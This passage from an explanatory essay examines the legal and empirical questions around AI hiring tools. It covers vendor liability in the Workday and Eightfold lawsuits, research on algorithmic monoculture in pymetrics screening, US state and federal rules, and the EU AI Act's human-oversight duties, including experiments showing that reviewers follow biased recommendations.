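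The claim about testing is hard for an outsider to check. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had curated it and attorney-client privilege therefore protects it. Without such protection, companies might test less, since their opponents could get the results. But the protection also means that the public is asked to trust tests whose data even the people suing Workday can't see.

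### Who rejected the payroll clerk

Suppose our hospital group uses a tool that labels applications in this way. It gives the payroll clerk, who is now 56, a "low", and the clerk gets a form letter. Several people contributed to this result, and each of them has an answer:

| Who | What they did | What they could reply |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's managers | Sold software that compares skills | The hospital decides whom to hire |
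| The head of HR | Bought the software and switched on the labels | The vendor said it had tested for bias |
| The payroll manager | Asked for a certificate that only recent graduates tend to have | I never saw this application |
| The recruiter | Opened only the "strong" and "good" applications | There were 140, and the labels were there to save time |

All four replies may be true. The model can't be fined or asked to explain its motives, so if everyone else passes on the blame, nobody is held responsible for the rejection. Yet another company may be involved, since Mobley's complaint alleges that Workday's tools incorporate those of pymetrics, which sells assessment games. Workday told the court, without offering evidence, that the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' AI.

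The agent theory deals with this by letting applicants hold more than one party liable. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends it using the common law of agency, the judge-made rules for people who act on behalf of others. Under these rules, a vendor is an employer's agent if both agree that the vendor will act for the employer and under the employer's control. Control is difficult to establish because an employer can't look inside the vendor's model. Chang replies that the right to control is what counts, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can switch features off, check the results, overrule them or cancel the contract.

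If Chang is right, Workday hurts its own case by arguing that customers can freely reconfigure or ignore the software, because the more freely they can do so, the easier it is to show that Workday works under their control. Workday could say instead that customers have no such control, but then it would be harder to insist that customers make all the decisions.

Chang is arguing for one side, and higher courts may disagree. Workday relies on *Miller v. Maxwell's*, in which the federal appeals court for the western states held that individual supervisors are not personally liable for discrimination. Lin answered that the earlier court wanted to protect people of limited means, a concern that does not apply to a software company. Because she refused an immediate appeal on the age ruling, the appeals court may not consider these questions for some time.

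Vendor liability also has a practical advantage. If a matching model undervalues older applicants, the hospital can only stop using it, while the vendor can correct it for every customer. But the vendor didn't ask for the certificate in our example, and holding it responsible for every unfair result would give the payroll manager less reason to write a better advertisement. Chang would treat a vendor as an agent if it influences the decision, for example by scoring applicants, but not if it only stores their files.

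### One vendor, many employers

An *algorithmic monoculture* is a market in which many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied one in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using records from pymetrics. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. They did not examine Workday or Mobley's applications.

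Applicants played up to 16 of pymetrics' games. For each client, the vendor trained a model to distinguish at least 50 people who already did the job from people chosen at random from its database. This resembles MultiCo's method, but uses current staff instead of top performers. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. About 42% of applications missed this threshold. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections because employers, with an average of 2,404 applications per position, were unlikely to consider applicants who weren't recommended.

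The results seemed fair overall but looked worse when each position was examined separately. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, an impact ratio of 0.90. But in 10.6% of the positions tested, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%.

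An invented example shows how an average can hide this. A vendor screens 100 Black and 100 white applicants for a warehouse job and recommends 60 of the Black applicants and 45 of the white applicants. For a finance job, it screens the same number from each group and recommends 30 Black and 45 white applicants. Each group gets 90 recommendations, so the ratio of Black to white recommendation rates is 1.0 overall, but it is 0.67 for the finance job. New York City's guidance allows a vendor to pool data from several employers for its audit, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that this can conceal such differences.

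They then looked at people who had applied for several positions. Of those who applied for four, 10% got no recommendation. If four independent assessors each rejected 42% of people, only about 3% would be rejected by all four (0.42⁴). Of those who applied for ten, 4% were rejected every time, whereas the same rough calculation predicts about one person in 6,000. The researchers' own comparison, which used the actual rejection rate for each position, also found far more people rejected for every position they applied for than chance would produce.

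One reason is that pymetrics kept a person's game results for 330 days and reused them for each new application, so someone who played badly because of a headache could be judged on that result for most of a year. In rarer cases, different employers used the same model. The study found 42 such models, and an applicant to two employers that shared one got the same score from both.

People who are rejected everywhere they apply might just be weaker candidates, whom independent recruiters would also have turned down. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they can't rule this out. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Those rejections looked as though each company had decided independently. But the researchers had made the fictitious applicants about equally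 appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that might lead separate employers to reject the same person. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the repeated rejection is due to the shared vendor.

"Rejected everywhere" also needs qualifying. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and got usable results for 939 people. Everyone passed at least 52 models, so no one was shut out of the whole market, but some had applied only where they would fail. If applicants kept to jobs related to their earlier choices, they would need about 25 applications to reduce the risk of failing every time to below one in 1,000, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

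The data come from one vendor, whose games may work differently from résumé screening, and only about 40% of applicants had stated their race. In Matty Smith's interview with the researchers (Smith, 2026, *Q&A*), Sarah Bana says that the paper contains no causal evidence. She suspects that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, one game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone close to poverty may have learned to be more careful. She advises employers to let a random group of applicants past the screen and see how they do, much as Kelan suggests with "wildcards".

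Some philosophers doubt that monoculture is as harmful as this suggests. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) responds to Kathleen Creel, one of the study's authors, who argues that monoculture can shut people out of opportunities such as employment. The paper questions her emphasis on whether a human considers an application rather than on whether the applicant gets the job. This is a fair objection, because using ten different screening tools doesn't create more jobs. But it might spread rejections more evenly, and a few months without work for many people may do less damage than years without it for a few.

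Discrimination law may offer nothing to someone who is rejected everywhere, because it compares groups. The people whom a vendor's models repeatedly turn down may have only a slow reaction time in common, rather than a race, age or disability.

### A right to see the score

A second lawsuit, which does not depend on showing discrimination, might help such people. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, job seekers are suing a company that sells software for ranking candidates. They allege that Eightfold compiles profiles of applicants and scores how well they suit a job, and that the plaintiffs had no chance to see or correct the results. They argue that such a score is a *consumer report*, like the credit and background reports that employers order from outside companies.

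The Fair Credit Reporting Act has regulated these reports since 1970. An employer has to tell the applicant before obtaining one and get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer has to provide a copy and a summary of the applicant's rights. The applicant can then dispute mistakes with the company that compiled the report, which normally has 30 days to investigate.

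Suppose software has misread our payroll clerk's résumé and recorded no experience. To use Mobley's theory, the clerk would need evidence that the tool puts a whole group at a disadvantage, which requires data on thousands of other applicants. Under Kistler's theory, the clerk would get a copy of the profile, see the mistake and ask for a correction, whatever the clerk's age or race. If the vendor reuses the profile elsewhere, one correction might also prevent several more rejections.

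But correcting a profile only helps if it contains a mistake. If the profile is accurate and the model gives older applicants low scores, the clerk can read the score and still not get the job. Mobley's theory could force the vendor to change the model, but Kistler's could not.

The law defines a consumer reporting agency as, roughly, a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. Eightfold has denied scraping social media and says it works with data that candidates share or employers provide. If so, it can argue that it only helps employers read their own files, which is close to Workday's argument that its customers make the decisions. In October 2026, Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, described both lawsuits as tests of their legal theories, so employers don't yet know whether the credit reporting law covers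 candidate scores.

### States move in as Washington withdraws

Several states have meanwhile written their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, intended or not, and has required them to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. It also forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups.

California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated hiring tools. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and a court may consider whether they tested for bias. A company that wants credit for its testing would presumably have to show the results. From January 2027, the state's privacy rules will also require many larger businesses to tell applicants about automated decisions and explain them on request, which is part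 of what the Kistler plaintiffs want.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that set duties for vendors as well as employers. Under it, rejected applicants would get a reason, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal. In 2025 lawmakers postponed its start to June 30, 2026, and debate over its text continued into 2026, so older summaries are unreliable on what employers there must do now.

The federal government has moved in the other direction. In January 2025 the EEOC removed its guidance on AI hiring tools from its website. In April President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" and directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing that liability. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Six months later, its lawyers attacked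 the EEOC's employee selection guidelines.

None of this changed the text of the employment laws, which only Congress can amend. Private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact, and Mobley's case has continued throughout. After the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024, Workday argued that earlier rulings protecting older applicants had relied on such deference. HR Dive reports that Lin rejected this argument in March 2026. Chang expects the agent theory to survive for a similar reason, because it rests on the words "any agent" and not on the EEOC's reading of them.

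Still, the change leaves more enforcement to rejected applicants, who often don't know that an employer used such software. Claims Journal cites experts who think this is one reason there have been so few lawsuits.

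## The European Union's demand for human oversight

American applicants often have to sue before they can learn anything about the software that screened them. The European Union's AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), instead gives vendors and employers duties that apply before anyone is rejected, including having a person oversee the tool. Oversight protects applicants only if that person notices and corrects the tool's mistakes.

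### Which tools are high-risk

The Act puts AI for recruiting and selecting people in its high-risk class. The reason, in the passage that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces as *Recital 57*, is that such systems can appreciably affect people's career prospects and livelihoods. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives examples on its help desk for the Act:

| What the tool does | High-risk? |
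|---|---|
| Ranks applicants or labels them "high fit" or "low fit" | Yes |
| Scores answers to interview questions | Yes |
| Chooses which social media users see a job advertisement | Yes |
| Sorts the contents of résumés into a database that recruiters search | No |
| Schedules interviews | No |
| Suggests changes to a candidate's own résumé, for the candidate only | No |

The fourth example is debatable. A parser that separates our payroll clerk's jobs from their dates can keep the clerk from appearing in any search, yet the Commission considers sorting résumés a narrow task with no material effect on selection.

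In New York City, an employer can avoid an audit by stating that people make the real decision. This would not work under the AI Act, because human involvement does not affect whether a tool is high-risk, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Vendors also decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, though they must document their reasons.

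The Act probably doesn't cover the simplest filters, because its definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. If the hospital group automatically rejects everyone who answers "no" to a question about weekend work, applicants would have to rely on data protection law instead.

### What vendors and employers will have to do

Vendors of high-risk tools will have to manage risks, look for and correct bias, keep technical documentation, and design each tool so that a person can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that this person be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret its output, and "remain aware" of automation bias, or over-reliance on the tool.

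Employers will have to follow the vendor's instructions and choose overseers who have what the European Commission's *Article 26* calls "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Employers must also tell applicants that they are using a high-risk tool. A rejected applicant who believes the decision harmed their fundamental rights can ask what part the tool played and what the main elements of the decision were. The applicant could learn that a low match score counted heavily, but not necessarily how the model calculated it.

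Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies to hiring |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | Data protection limits on automated decisions |
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on emotion recognition at work |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk recruitment tools |
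| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older tools intended for public authorities |

Older tools get a further exemption. If a vendor puts a tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The vendor can sell the unchanged tool to new customers after that date. This gives vendors a reason to leave old models alone, even though those models may need correcting most. The exemption's effect will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining a model as a significant change.

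The amendment also eases the conflict between testing for bias, which requires sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity, and the legal limits on using that data. The original Act let vendors of high-risk tools use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. Employers may now do so too where other data would not be enough, but this permission doesn't require them to test their tools.

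### The ban on reading candidates' emotions

The Act bans AI that infers emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidance, the Commission interprets "workplace" to include candidates in a hiring process. The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it does not apply to a tool that scores only a transcript, as HireVue says its own does. One Italian vendor admitted to Sartori and Collett in 2023 that its product analysed emotion in candidates' voices, a feature that would now be illegal to sell for hiring.

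Software that infers personality from video is a harder case. Traits such as conscientiousness are not emotions, so a vendor might argue that its software can keep analysing faces as long as it reports traits instead of feelings. The software would still be classed as high-risk, but that classification has few consequences until December 2027.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to hiring. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An employer that relies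 on contractual necessity or consent must still let the applicant ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for employers to avoid these requirements by having a recruiter click "reject". SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued, much as Workday does, that its customers made the actual decisions.

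According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law's protection of borrowers. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

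Applicants can face the same gap between a vendor and a recruiter. But the ruling was about credit, and Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it depended on a factual finding about what banks did with the scores. A court would need similar evidence about what recruiters do with theirs.

### A recruiter who advances everyone the tool has passed

Suppose a hospital group in the EU buys a tool that gives 40 of its 140 payroll applicants a passing score. The recruiter invites all 40 to an interview and rejects the other 100 by form letter without opening their applications. A person took part, but nobody considered those 100 applicants. If a court applied the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score would very probably count as the decision. The recruiter's freedom to open the other applications would be a weak defence, because the banks in that case had also been free to ignore a low score.

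The answer is less clear if the recruiter opens all 100 applications, and the CJEU did not set a percentage that would settle it. If the recruiter spends ten seconds on each and overturns one rejection, the score still determines the outcome in 99% of cases. It is much harder to argue that the tool decided if the recruiter reads each application properly and overturns 15.

A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, since a careful recruiter may agree with a good tool. The hospital group could test whether recruiters are reviewing the applications by including a few with deliberately wrong scores. A recruiter who is reviewing them should catch most of the wrong scores.

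### People who screen with a biased tool

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), tested whether people correct a biased tool. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for online studies, and analysed 1,526 screening tasks by 528 of them. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any task in which a participant chose him. In the remaining tasks, participants therefore chose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

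Everyone did the first task without AI. In the next three, they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers simulated the recommendations and took the size of the moderate bias from tests of three real language models. For some participants the biased recommendations matched common stereotypes about race and status, and for others they went against them. The 16 occupations ranged from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. These are the results for the high-status jobs:

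| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and resisted its severe bias only slightly. Results for the low-status jobs were similar. The recommendations influenced even participants who considered them poor. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they had been without AI.

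Among participants who said the recommendations had not been important to them, severe bias that matched the stereotypes changed choices by only 4 percentage points on average, while severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49. They may have recognised the familiar prejudice and missed the other. This is a problem for the AI Act's idea that overseers should remain aware of automation bias, since people can distrust a tool and still follow it.

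The experiment has important limits. Most participants were not professional recruiters, although those with more hiring experience did no better. The four main candidates were also equally good, so a participant could reasonably use the recommendation to break a tie without hiring anyone worse. The experiment shows how a tool's bias can persist despite human review, but not whether reviewers would notice a recommendation to hire someone unsuitable. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux tested this and found that French professionals often followed an algorithm's bad advice.

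Evidence from field studies is more mixed. The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed often felt more in control than they were. Managers at the Swedish food retailer did depart from the software's list, but this made the outcome less diverse.

### What would make oversight real

A reviewer needs several things to be able to correct a tool, and the AI Act requires only some of them:

| What reviewers need | What the Act will require of employers |
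|---|---|
| Time | No set amount, though "necessary support" might include it |
| Training | Overseers must have it |
| Authority to disagree | Overseers must have it |
| Records of overrides | Employers must keep the tool's logs, but need not record why a recruiter disagreed |
| Help from worker representatives | Employers must inform them before using the tool, but don't need their consent |

Time is probably the easiest to neglect. At one minute per résumé, roughly what Wilson and colleagues allowed, reading 140 applications takes 2 hours and 20 minutes, or 70 hours for 30 such vacancies. An employer that bought the tool to save this time has little reason to let recruiters spend it reading applications.

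Training helps only if it changes what people choose. In the American experiment, some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% among these participants. But none of the individual comparisons behind this figure was statistically significant, so the result justifies further research but not paying for a training course. The 2026 amendment also weakened the Act's general duty to teach staff about AI. Employers must now support such learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

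A recruiter may have the authority to overrule the tool but avoid doing so. If they advanced a candidate with a low score who then did badly, they would have to defend the decision, whereas nobody would blame them for following the score. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers behind the experiment, told the University of Washington that the people using AI should not carry all the responsibility and that developers have to reduce bias too.

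Records would let an employer see whether oversight changes anything. According to INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, employers must keep the tool's logs for at least six months. These may show what score the clerk received, but an employer also needs to know who looked at the application, for how long, and why they agreed or disagreed with the tool. The same records would show a manager which recruiters disagree most often. If recruiters expect to be punished for disagreeing, they will learn to agree, and managers will have used the records to discipline the people who were supposed to check the tool.

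Worker representatives could help prevent this, for example by negotiating a minimum reading time or a ban on managers using override rates to assess recruiters. *Obligations on deployers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, confirms that employers must inform representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk tool. National law may give representatives more power than the Act does. Applicants don't work for the employer yet, so they usually have no representatives of their own.

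### Cost and consistency

Employers object to the cost of complying, and EU lawmakers partly accepted the objection. They justified the delay to 2027 in their amendment by saying that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Technical standards were late, and some countries had not yet set up the necessary authorities. Employers also face legal uncertainty. Lewis Silkin's *AI recruitment*, written by employment lawyers before the Commission published its examples, warns that the scope of the exemption for low-risk uses is unclear. These are good reasons to postpone paperwork but weaker ones to postpone having someone read rejected applications, which requires no technical standard.

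A second objection is that human review makes hiring less consistent. MultiCo's HR manager defended fixed cut-off scores for this reason. If one recruiter makes an exception for a candidate who scored 58 and a colleague rejects another with the same score, the second candidate can fairly complain. Human judgment also varies over time, as Avery and colleagues found when recruiters' scores drifted during the day. A fixed rule at least treats equal scores equally, and outsiders can test it more easily than they can test a recruiter's judgment.

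But a consistent tool also repeats its mistakes. If it misreads two-column résumés, every applicant who uses that layout gets an unfairly low score, and sticking to the cut-off protects nobody. Employers can keep much of the benefit of consistency by treating an override as a possible sign of a wider fault. A recruiter who finds that the tool has lost the payroll clerk's work history should correct that record, and the hospital group should then recheck every two-column résumé it has rejected.
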